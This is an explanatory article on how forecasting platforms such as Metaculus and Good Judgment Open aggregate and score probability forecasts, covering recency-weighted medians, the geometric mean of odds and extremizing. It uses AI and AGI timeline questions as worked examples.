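# Aggregation rules and track records on AI forecasting questions

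## How forecasting platforms collect, combine and score predictions

A forecasting platform is a website that collects probabilities for future events from many people, combines them into one number and later compares that number with what happened. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open ask people directly for their probabilities. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets. People there buy and sell shares that pay out if an event occurs, and the share price serves as the probability.

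A forecasting platform publishes an aggregate, which is one forecast that a fixed rule computes from many people's forecasts. In June 2026, for example, Metaculus displayed an 85% chance, based on 59 forecasters, that the United States would pass a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. Nobody can check that forecast until the law passes or 2030 arrives, but readers can check the platform's track record, which is how its earlier aggregates turned out. A track record depends on which questions the platform asks, how it combines the answers, which scoring formula it applies and when it takes the score.

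### The life of a question

On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question. An invented example is "Will a robot run by an AI system cook a three-course dinner in an unfamiliar home before 2029?" Moderators choose which proposals to publish and edit the wording, which matters because people have to agree afterwards on whether the event happened. The resolution criteria, a text that accompanies the question, have to state in advance such things as whether a human handing the robot a pan disqualifies it and whether a company's own video counts as proof. On the site, "before 2029" means before midnight Universal Time at the start of 1 January 2029.

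Suppose the question opens on 1 January 2027 and is scheduled to close at the end of 2028. At first, Metaculus hides the aggregate from everyone so that the first few forecasts don't sway later ones. It calls this the hidden period. Forecasters move a slider to any value between 0.1% and 99.9%, and they can change their forecast as often as they like until the question closes.

Each person's latest forecast is a standing forecast, which counts until they change or withdraw it. The aggregate can move when people join or leave, even if no one revises their prediction. Metaculus gives an example with a five-day question and three forecasters. On the first day Alex enters 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median, or middle value, is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, which lowers the median to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, which lowers it to 50%.

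People also forget about their forecasts, so Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after a set period unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. The default period is 10% of the question's lifetime, which would be about 73 days for the dinner question. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that forecasters there cannot withdraw, which keeps them from abandoning bad forecasts. The site carries each forecast forward until its owner replaces it.

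Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a Metaculus question. For example, a question might ask whether a robot will cook a particular dinner before 2029. If one does so in the summer of 2028, the administrators resolve the question Yes and forecasting ends early. If none has done so when 2029 begins, they resolve it No. They can also cancel a question if the facts are unclear or the wording is flawed, in which case nobody receives a score. On Manifold, the question's creator decides the answer, and moderators overrule the creator only in exceptional cases.

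The dinner question is binary, meaning the answer is Yes or No. A numeric question might be how many homes will have such a robot at the end of 2028, and a date question might be when the first robot will manage the dinner. For both of these, the forecaster enters a probability distribution, a curve that is higher over likelier values. The best-known AI questions have this form. Metaculus reported that in June 2026 the aggregate forecast for when someone will devise, test and announce the first general AI system had a median of February 2033, with the middle half of the probability between March 2029 and June 2041. About 1,900 people had forecast on that question. A related Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), closes on 1 January 2200.

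Platforms also split long-range questions into parts, so one part can be scored long before the others. For example, a question group from Metaculus (2023) is about the year by which AI will resolve the site's own binary questions. The part for 2025 has resolved No, while the parts for 2030 and 2035 are still open. The group closes at the end of 2049.

### The number on display

Metaculus displays the Community Prediction, which is a recency-weighted median: a median in which newer forecasts count for more than older ones.

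Good Judgment Open draws a consensus line from the newest 40% of its forecasters' current forecasts. Since 19 August 2022 the line has been the mean of those forecasts. Before then it was the median, and questions that resolved earlier still show the median. The two can differ widely. If the five newest forecasts on an unlikely event are 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16%. The site's leaderboards instead compare each person's score with the median score of everyone who has a current forecast, including those with older forecasts. As the site explains to users, a forecaster can therefore beat the consensus line and still score worse than the crowd.

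Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading prices instead of a median. Manifold uses a play currency called mana, and a share that pays M1 if the answer is Yes costs M0.75 when the displayed probability is 75%. Traders buy from one another when their offers match, and otherwise from an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. On Polymarket, traders deal only with one another, and the site displays the midpoint between the highest price anyone will pay and the lowest price anyone will accept. If those are 34 and 40 cents, the site displays 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would get 34. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket shows the price of the last trade, which may be old if the market is quiet.

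Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* describes a similar system, in which a 70-cent Yes share stands for a 70% chance and the buyers of a Yes and a No together put up one dollar. In *Price Graph*, Kalshi warns that the percentages represent traders' shared beliefs, not absolute probabilities. For numeric markets, it shows a single figure derived from the trades, such as 6.8 inches of snow in the *Forecast Graph* example.

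Polymarket and Metaculus arrive at a figure of 37% in different ways. The Metaculus figure is close to the view of a middle forecaster, and each person counts equally however strong their opinion. A market price settles where the money on both sides balances, so a confident trader with a lot of money has more influence.

### Scoring a single forecast

The simplest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where Yes is 1 and No is 0. A 70% forecast on an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Good Judgment Open adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so the same 70% forecast scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 there. Its scale runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. A Brier score of 0.2 is therefore mediocre on the 0-to-1 scale but quite good on the 0-to-2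 scale.

Metaculus builds its scores on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the 70% forecast that is ln 0.7 = −0.36. Here higher is better, and 0 is perfect. The two measures differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong:

| Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
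| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes its Brier score if it is wrong, but worsens its log score by 2.3 points. If the forecast is right, its log score improves by 0.009.

Numeric and date questions need a measure that gives credit for near misses. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats the forecast as a long series of binary forecasts ("before March 2027?", "before April 2027?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. With the question's range rescaled from 0 to 1, a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly scores 2 × (0.5³ / 3) = 0.083 if the outcome falls exactly in the middle. A forecaster who puts all the probability on one date and misses by a fifth of the range scores 0.2.

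Calibration is how closely the probabilities in a set of forecasts match how often the events happen. If 20 events each got a 70% forecast, about 14 of them should occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40% of a platform's AI questions resolve Yes, a person who answers 40% to every one of them is perfectly calibrated but earns a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

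### Why honest forecasts score best

Some plausible scoring formulas reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on a six. If the score were simply the probability given to the correct outcome, an honest forecast of 17% would average 0.72, while a forecaster who knowingly understated the chance as 5% would average 0.80. The log score rewards the honest forecast in this example, averaging −0.45 for 17%, −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

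A formula under which nobody can expect to do better than by stating their true belief is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule for probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The Brier score, the log score and CRPS are all proper, and for the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to see why. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but says p, the score to expect is

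q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating one's belief, and it is zero only when the stated probability p equals the believed probability q. The term q(1 − q) measures the uncertainty of the event itself and does not depend on the forecast. It is largest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. Even an ideal forecaster will therefore score badly on a set of inherently uncertain questions.

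However, Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If 19 of 20 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who always says 99.9% gets an average Brier score of 0.05 and beats one who always says 80%, who gets 0.07. On the log score, the 80% forecaster wins, with an average of −0.29 against −0.35.

### Scores over the life of a forecast

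When a forecaster updates a prediction, most platforms score each version in proportion to how long it stood. Suppose a forecaster reaffirms 20% on the dinner question throughout 2027 and moves to 80% on 1 January 2028, and the robot succeeds on 1 July 2028. Metaculus's Baseline score, a rescaled log score on which 50% earns 0, gives −132 for the 20% forecast and +68 for the 80% forecast. The 20% forecast stood for half of the scheduled two years and the 80% forecast for a quarter. The last quarter, after the early resolution, counts as 0, so the total is ½ × (−132) + ¼ × 68 + ¼ × 0 = −49.

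The dinner question can end early only with a Yes. If the average covered only the days up to the resolution, the early days would weigh more whenever the answer was Yes, and a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. The zeros prevent this, but they look unfair to people who were right, and Metaculus devotes a section to that complaint. Good Judgment Open averages daily Brier scores over the days when a person had a forecast, which in this case gives 0.88, against 0.5 for someone who said 50% throughout.

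A spot score counts only the forecast in effect at one set moment. The same forecaster's spot score would be −132 if taken at any time in 2027 and +68 if taken in the spring of 2028.

### Three meanings of "track record"

People use "track record" for an individual's scores, an aggregate's scores and the accuracy page that a platform publishes. Over enough questions, an individual's scores are evidence of skill relative to chance (the Baseline score) or to other forecasters on the same questions (the Peer score). Platforms score the aggregate with the same formulas, as if it were one more participant. Metaculus finds that its Community Prediction does better than most of the people who contribute to it, because it is less noisy and updates more often. A crowd of fairly ordinary forecasters can therefore produce a good aggregate.

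A platform's published track record depends on which questions are included, when the forecasts are sampled, and which score is used. The builder of Calibration City, a website that compared Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, wrote on the funding site Manifund that they were reluctant to show one overall Brier score per platform, because the platforms differ so much that the comparison would mislead.

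Metaculus' own figures differ nearly as much. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the Community Prediction on questions on all subjects that resolved in 2021. In 2023, three Metaculus staff members scored it on the site's 64 resolved binary questions about AI and got 0.207. They were responding to a claim that the forecasts were "near chance", which was based on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of AI questions. The staff had an obvious interest in the answer, but part of their defense follows from the algebra above, because even a perfect forecaster should expect a score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true chance between about 30% and 70%. They suspected that AI questions are harder than most but had no direct way to show it.

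Forecasters may know less about AI than about elections, or the AI questions may have been inherently harder to predict. The scores alone don't show which is true, or how much of a published record comes from skill and how much from the aggregation rule and the sample of questions.

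## The recency-weighted median

Part of a crowd's score comes from the rule that turns many forecasts into one. Metaculus publishes its rule, and anyone can check it with a calculator. For a binary question, the Community Prediction takes four steps:

1. Take each person's standing forecast.
2. Number these forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest (N).
3. Give forecast number n a weight in proportion to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
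4. Sort the forecasts from the lowest probability to the highest and add up their weights in that order. The Community Prediction is the forecast at which the running total passes half of all the weight.

Metaculus excludes bots' forecasts by default. For numeric and date questions, it uses the same weights to combine everyone's distributions into one, and the headline date is the median of that distribution. Metaculus describes the result as responsive to big changes of opinion but "fairly insensitive to outliers".

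The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates. The second-newest forecast gets the same weight whether it is an hour or a year older than the newest.

### How much weight the newest forecasts carry

The forecast k places behind the newest has the number N − k. When k is small compared with N, √(N − k) is close to √N − k/(2√N), so this forecast weighs about e^(−k/(2√N)) times as much as the newest. Adding up the weights, the newest k forecasters together hold a share of roughly

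1 − e^(−k/(2√N)).

The newest √N forecasters hold 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of the total weight. It takes the newest 2 ln 2 × √N, or about 1.4√N, to hold half. On a question with 1,600 forecasters, the newest 55 or so have about as much weight as everyone else combined. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N people have to forecast or update before the Community Prediction changes substantially.

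Uneven weights also make a crowd effectively smaller. The usual measure is the effective number of forecasters, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each forecaster's weight. It equals the actual number of forecasters, N, when all weights are equal, and 1 when one person holds all the weight. For Metaculus's weights, it is close to 4√N − 6.

| Forecasters (N) | Newest √N forecasters | Their share of the weight | Effective number |
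|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 56% | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 43% | 34 |
| 298 | 17 | 41% | 63 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 40% | 154 |

A crowd of 1,600 is sixteen times as large as a crowd of 100 but has only four and a half times the effective number. Strictly, this measure applies to a weighted mean of independent forecasts, but it gives a fair idea of how a median behaves. Metaculus's recency weighting reduces the crowd's ability to cancel out individual errors, so it is worth using only if the newer forecasts contain information that the older ones lack.

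### Nine forecasts, four aggregates

Suppose nine people have current forecasts on the robot dinner question. From oldest to newest, the forecasts are 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 70%, as might happen after a series of impressive demonstrations. The weights run from e^1 = 2.7 for the oldest to e^3 = 20.1 for the newest and add up to 91.9.

| Forecast | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
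|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 3.0% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 15.3% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

The first six forecasts have 44.4% of the weight and the first seven have 59.7%. The running total passes one half at the seventh forecast, so the recency-weighted median is that forecast, 45%. The plain median, with equal weights, is the fifth forecast, 20%.

The other two common aggregates are averages. The mean of the nine probabilities is 31%. The geometric mean of odds gives 28%. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the nine odds and converts the result back to a probability.

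| Aggregate | Forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 31% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Recency-weighted median | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The same nine opinions can therefore produce a Brier score of 0.64 or 0.30 on the same event, depending on the rule. One outcome doesn't show which rule was better, because the highest forecast always scores best on a Yes and the lowest always scores best on a No. The forecast closest to the true chance has the best expected score, so the recency-weighted median is better than the plain median here if the true chance is above 32.5%, halfway between 20% and 45%.

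The recency-weighted median depends heavily on the order in which the forecasts arrived. If the same nine had come in the opposite order, with the optimists first, it would be 15%, and the other three aggregates would be unchanged.

### What a median keeps and what it discards

A median depends on which forecasts lie above and below the middle, not on how far away they are. This protects it against mistakes and pranks. If the newest forecaster in the example enters 99.9% instead of 70%, neither median changes, but the mean rises from 31% to 34% and the geometric mean of odds rises from 28% to 43%.

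Recency weighting removes some of this protection. One extreme forecast still cannot move the median far, but the three most recent forecasters hold 56% of the weight in the example, so if they are all wrong in the same direction, the median will be too.

The same property loses information when the extreme forecasts come from people who know something, because an informed minority can move a median only as far as the next forecast or two, however strong its evidence is. Suppose the two people at 10% learn that the only company working on such a robot has shut down, and they both move to 0.1%. If their places in the order stay the same, neither median changes. The mean falls by only two points, to 29%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 28% to 12%.

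The gap between two median forecasts can also differ from the median gap that forecasters expect. Suppose three people forecast when a weak form of general AI will arrive and when a stronger form will. The first says 2028 and 2030, the second 2030 and 2040, and the third 2035 and 2036. The median dates are 2030 and 2036, which suggests a gap of six years. But the three people expect gaps of two, ten and one years, and the median of those is two. A commenter in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* made this point about Metaculus's AI questions. Another added that different people may be forecasting on each question. An odd gap between two of the site's AI dates is therefore weak evidence that anyone's beliefs are incoherent.

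### The case for the geometric mean of odds

One argument for averaging odds, noted in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), is that the result is sensitive to differences between very low probabilities. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider gives it 0.1%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

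Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after aggregation, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose all nine forecasters in the example see a robot demonstration and agree that it is four times as likely if the answer is Yes as if it is No. Each of them should then multiply their odds by 4. The geometric mean of odds becomes 60% in either order, while the mean becomes 58% in one order and 64% in the other. This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to the mean, but it doesn't count against a median in this case. If everyone's odds grow by the same factor, the middle forecaster stays in the middle, so the plain median goes from 20% to 50% in either order.

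Third, the best rule depends on how much evidence forecasters share. Suppose two people began at even odds and are now both at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they read the same article, the right combined forecast is still 80%, which is what the geometric mean of odds gives. If each has separate evidence, their odds should multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists repeated evidence as one of the situations where geometric pooling is exactly right. Forecasters on a public website read much of the same news but not all of it, so the best answer is probably somewhere in between, which is why some aggregators extremize, or push the combined forecast further from 50%.

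An easy mistake is to average the probabilities geometrically without converting them to odds. For the nine forecasts, that gives 25% for Yes and 65% for No, which add up to only 90%. Dividing each figure by that sum brings Yes back to 28%.

None of this guarantees better forecasts in practice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also notes that the simple mean often beats more sophisticated methods, because they tend to overfit past data.

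### Comparisons on resolved questions

An early-2020s comparison scored each rule on 847 resolved binary Metaculus questions, with and without the e^√n weights. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recency weights | Log score, equal weights | Log score, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | −0.438 | −0.392 |
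| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | −0.417 | −0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | −0.409 | −0.370 |

The geometric mean of odds had the best results on both scores, but the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of average. Recency weighting improved every Brier score by at least 0.013, while switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds improved Brier scores by at most 0.008. The gap between the rules nearly disappeared on the 330 most recent questions. With recency weights, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the mean 0.094.

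The raw geometric mean of probabilities, calculated without rescaling Yes and No to add up to 100%, did slightly better than any rule in the table, with a Brier score of 0.114. This is probably because Metaculus forecasters used to overestimate the chance of Yes, and this method lowers every forecast. The advantage disappeared when the comparison was rerun later. Small differences between pooling rules can easily be due to a bias in one crowd at one time.

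The test also seems to have used each question's final aggregate. Old forecasts are most out of date at that point, so recency weighting has the best chance of helping.

Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, got a less favorable result for recency. They used 650 Metaculus questions averaging 893 forecasts each, and scored the aggregates at an early, a middle and a late point in each question's life. The plain median had a Brier score of 0.143 and the plain mean 0.147. The median of the newest 20% of forecasts also scored 0.143, and an exponential discount on older forecasts scored 0.151, worse than no weighting.

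The tests discounted older forecasts more steeply than Metaculus's rule does, so this result doesn't refute the rule. Hassoun and colleagues' exponential discount gave each forecast 90% of the weight of the next newer one. That caps the effective number of forecasts at 19 however many people take part, whereas Metaculus's e^√n weights would give about 114 for 893 forecasts. Their data also didn't identify forecasters, so a person who updated ten times counted ten times. The result does show that favoring recent forecasts can hurt if it shrinks the effective crowd too much.

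Their own method discounts old forecasts only when opinion seems to have shifted. It sorts the forecasts into five probability ranges and estimates, for each moment, how likely it is that earlier and later forecasts come from different distributions. Forecasts made since the last probable change get most of the weight. On a question about whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, forecasts rose in early August 2017. Two months later, the method gave weights between 0.8 and 1 to forecasts made after that shift and less than 0.25 to earlier ones. Its median scored 0.137 across the 650 questions, the best of the methods they tried.

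Metaculus discounts a forecast according to how many newer ones exist, whether or not anything has happened in the world. A burst of 40 forecasts prompted by a newsletter reduces the weight of older forecasts as much as 40 prompted by a major discovery.

### The AGI question with 298 forecasters

In April 2022, shortly after Google announced its large language model PaLM, users of the forum LessWrong argued about how soon to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, to prepare for AGI to arrive within a few years. The author later withdrew the call for a fire alarm.

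One reader objected that Metaculus's forecasts had hardly changed in the previous few weeks. The author replied that the site showed a moving average of experts that might take months to catch up. Under the √N rule, the delay should be much shorter. The question had 298 forecasters, so about 18 new forecasts (√298 ≈ 17.3) should have been enough to move the median. Nearly that many had come in during the past week, and the median had gone from 2043 to 2039.

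The newest 18 of 298 forecasters hold about 43% of the weight. They can shift a date by four years without holding extreme views, because forecasts of AGI are so spread out. *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), a forum discussion from the same month, lists a median of 2045 for one Metaculus question on general AI, with the middle half of the probability between 2032 and 2067. Between 2032 and 2045, the combined probability rises by about two percentage points a year. At that rate, the median moves four years earlier when the probability of AGI before the old median date rises from 50% to about 58%. If the other 280 people stayed at 50% on average, the 18 would need to average just under 70%.

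The median had also shifted by many years before. According to a commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), it rose from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. Another commenter put it at 2036 in April 2022. The first commenter wondered whether the median rose because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 and fell because of PaLM.

### News or turnover

That explanation assumes that forecasters changed their minds. But the person who posted the April 2022 list warned that recent developments had brought in more forecasters, and new forecasters can move a median even if no one else changes their forecast.

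Suppose the first six of the nine people forecast early on, when the recency-weighted median was 20%. Three newcomers, excited by the demonstrations, then enter 45, 60 and 70%. The Community Prediction jumps to 45%, although none of the original six has changed their forecast. If the last three had instead been there from the start at around 20% and raised their forecasts to the same values after seeing the demonstrations, the final figure would also be 45%. In both cases, someone looking only at the chart of the Community Prediction would see a crowd that had become much more optimistic.

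The second case is better evidence about the demonstrations, because they persuaded people who had already thought about the question. In the first case, the newcomers may be experts drawn in by the news, or enthusiasts who already expected robots to cook dinner. Withdrawn forecasts create the same ambiguity.

To separate the two, one can recompute the aggregate from only those people who forecast both before and after a shift. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) does something close to this with well-known forecasters and AI researchers who have given at least two dated forecasts. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 nearly all of those who changed their forecasts moved them later, as did the Metaculus community. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again.

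Turnover therefore probably doesn't fully explain Metaculus's move in 2025, because individuals moved in the same direction. But these people are a small, prominent group, not a sample of the site's forecasters, and some of them changed their definition of AGI between forecasts.

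## Extremizing and weighting forecasters by past accuracy

A median or a mean can never be higher than the highest forecast or lower than the lowest. If five people each forecast 70%, every rule in the previous section gives 70%, even if each of the five has a different reason for thinking the event likely. Extremizing removes this limit. The aggregator averages the forecasters' log odds, as for the geometric mean of odds, and multiplies the average by a factor d greater than 1:

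log odds of the aggregate = d × (average log odds of the forecasts).

A common choice for the multiplier is d = 1.73. The nine forecasts on the robot dinner question have average log odds of −0.97, or a probability of 28%. Multiplying by 1.73 gives −1.67, or 16%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change, because its log odds are 0, and every other forecast moves further from 50%.

| Before | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
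|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After (d = 1.73) | 50% | 67% | 81% | 92% | 98% | 99.97% |

Lowering the dinner forecast from 28% to 16% improves its Brier score from 0.08 to 0.02 if no robot cooks the dinner, and worsens it from 0.52 to 0.71 if one does. Extremizing therefore improves the expected score only if the true chance is below about 22%, halfway between the two forecasts.

### Why averages tend to be too cautious

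Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, start from the fact that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a person can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as many as 90. Suppose three people read the same evidence with some random error and say 55%, 90% and 98.5%. On the log odds scale, the errors of the first and last are almost equal and opposite. But the mean of the three probabilities is only 81%, and its log odds must be multiplied by about 1.5 to bring it back to 90%.

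This can't be the only reason extremizing helps, because the median of the three is already 90%, and Baron and colleagues found that extremizing improved medians too. They think the other cause is that people know they are missing information. A person whose evidence points strongly towards Yes may still say 60%, because evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. Such a person can be perfectly calibrated. But the crowd as a whole has seen more evidence than any one member, so the average of their forecasts is too cautious. If missing information multiplies everyone's log odds by a fraction c, multiplying the crowd's log odds by 1/c undoes it. When c is one half, a crowd median of 60% should become 69%.

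Baron and colleagues estimated the best extremizing factor from 80 two-option questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. On each question, they split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise.

| Forecasters and rule | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
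| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Other forecasters, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Other forecasters, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits their account. The mean needs a larger factor than the median because both problems affect it, and the experts' forecasts need a smaller factor than the other forecasters', presumably because the experts think they are missing less information.

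The gains are probably overstated, though. Baron and colleagues chose each factor after they knew the outcomes. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, where the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most harm on questions like that. In later research they found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

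### Shared and separate evidence

How much to extremize depends on whether the forecasters share their evidence, as with the two people at 80% in the previous section. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) show in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that the forecasts alone don't determine the right factor. In their example, someone randomly draws one of two coins, one fair and one with two heads, and two people each see it land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so both people put the chance that the coin has two heads at 2/3.

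When two forecasters each give a probability of 2/3, the right combined forecast is 2/3 (an extremizing factor of 1) if they watched the same flip, and 4/5 (a factor of 2) if they watched separate flips.

Satopää and colleagues build a general model on the same idea. They picture all the evidence about an event as a pool of many small pieces, some for and some against, and the event happens if the total favors it. Each forecaster sees the sum of some part of the pool and gives the correct probability for that part. For two people who each see 30% of the pool, the model gives these typical best factors, on a scale close to log odds:

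| Share of each person's evidence that the other also has | All | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical best factor | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

On a single question, the best extremizing factor can be almost any number, including one below 1, because the unreported evidence may favor either outcome. But unless all the forecasters have the same evidence, moving the combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt.

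In the model, people who know more need more extremizing if the overlap between them stays the same. For two people who each see a separate 40% of the pool, the typical best factor is 3.5. In earlier data, however, Baron and colleagues found smaller factors for self-rated experts. Experts in one field read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their greater overlap may explain the difference.

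### A factor that needs no past data

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for an extremizing factor that does reasonably well however much the experts' evidence overlaps. Their benchmark is the forecast of someone who knows everything the experts know. They score each aggregate by how much of the benchmark's improvement over the prior it achieves, where the prior is the estimate someone would make with no evidence.

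In one of their simple examples, with nine experts, plain averaging captures 100% of the possible improvement if the experts have identical evidence, but only 21% if their evidence is completely separate. Extremizing by a factor of 1.8 captures 36% in both cases, and no other fixed factor guarantees as much. It does much worse than plain averaging if the experts all know the same things, but better if they don't.

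The main theorem covers a much wider range of cases. It assumes roughly that an extra expert's evidence is worth less the more evidence one already has. For k experts, the factor with the best guarantee they could prove is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

The extremizing factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.61 for nine and 1.72 for a hundred, and it approaches √3, or 1.73, as the number of experts grows. With nine experts, using this factor guarantees at least 25% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for plain averaging. On the dinner question, a factor of 1.61 instead of 1.73 would give 17% instead of 16%.

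These are worst-case guarantees, so a different factor could do much better on the questions people actually forecast. The theorem is also about averaging estimates of quantities such as GDP growth. Applying its factor to log odds is a guess by analogy, and only tests on resolved questions can support it.

### Extremizing from a base rate

Neyman and Roughgarden push the average away from the prior, which need not be 50%. This matters especially for rare events. If events of a certain kind happen 10% of the time, and two people each find a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds, both will forecast 18%. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by four, so the right forecast is 31%. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 2 gives 5%, which treats evidence for Yes as evidence for No.

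If b is the log odds of the base rate, the corrected formula is

log odds of the aggregate = b + d × (average log odds − b).

With d = 2 and a base rate of 10%, this gives exactly 31%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper from the early 2020s, also treats moving away from a prior probability as the more precise form of extremizing.

On a forecasting platform, an obvious candidate for the base rate is the share of past questions that resolved Yes, which was 36% for Metaculus's binary questions in the early 2020s. Using that base rate would move the dinner forecast from 28% to 22%, not 16%. But "questions on Metaculus" is an odd category to take a base rate from, because moderators can change the share of Yes answers by publishing different questions or by wording the same questions the other way round.

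### Tests on resolved questions

A test on 899 resolved binary questions from Metaculus compared these methods, using the site's recency weights for all of them.

| Aggregate | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.121 | −0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | −0.370 |
| Extremized from 50%, factor from the theorem | 0.111 | −0.351 |
| Extremized from 50%, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | −0.350 |
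| Extremized from 36%, factor from the theorem | 0.106 | −0.340 |

The theorem's factor did as well as one tuned to the answers, even though nobody had adjusted it to fit Metaculus. Extremizing from the base rate did best, but that rate, 36%, came from the same 899 questions, so a forecaster at the time would not have known it. The share of questions resolving Yes seems to have been fairly stable over the years, so an estimate from earlier questions might have done almost as well.

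The more recent *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports results from an AI system that makes ten separate forecasts on each question. On ForecastBench, a set of questions for comparing AI and human forecasters, the unadjusted forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Extremizing with a fixed factor of 1.73, taken from theory, lowered the score to 0.1085, and applying the same factor to the plain mean of the ten forecasts gave 0.1076. A correction fitted on a different set of questions did less well, with a score of 0.1104.

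The ten forecasts come from one system, and each run searches for news separately, so their evidence differs somewhat. But the runs have far more in common than ten people would, and the best extremizing factor in hindsight was still 2.27. That is probably more because each run is too cautious than because their evidence differs. Extremizing can therefore improve a score even when the "wisdom of crowds" has little to do with it.

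The team also estimated the best extremizing factor for superforecasters, people chosen for their top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, on the same questions. It was 1.72, almost exactly the theoretical value. The close match is partly luck, but the result suggests that combined forecasts from very good forecasters can still be too cautious.

### The case against extremizing Metaculus forecasts

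One critic, who compared many aggregation rules on Metaculus data, argued that extremizing had helped by correcting a bias that had since mostly disappeared. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. Extremizing is therefore bound to improve a record that includes the earlier years, but it may not improve future forecasts.

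The critic also pointed out that anyone who searches for the best factor after the fact will always find an improvement unless the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a platform gives a 70% forecast to each of 20 events, and 70% is exactly right. On average 14 will happen, but 12 or 16 would be an ordinary result. If 16 happen, the best factor in hindsight is 1.64, which turns 70% into 80%. If 12 happen, it is 0.48. Applying a factor of 1.64 to the next 20 events would make the expected Brier score worse by 0.01, because the original forecasts were already right.

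In a fairer test, the critic fitted the extremizing factor to the 100 most recently resolved questions and applied it to later ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized forecast did slightly better than the median and the geometric mean of odds, but the difference was negligible in practice.

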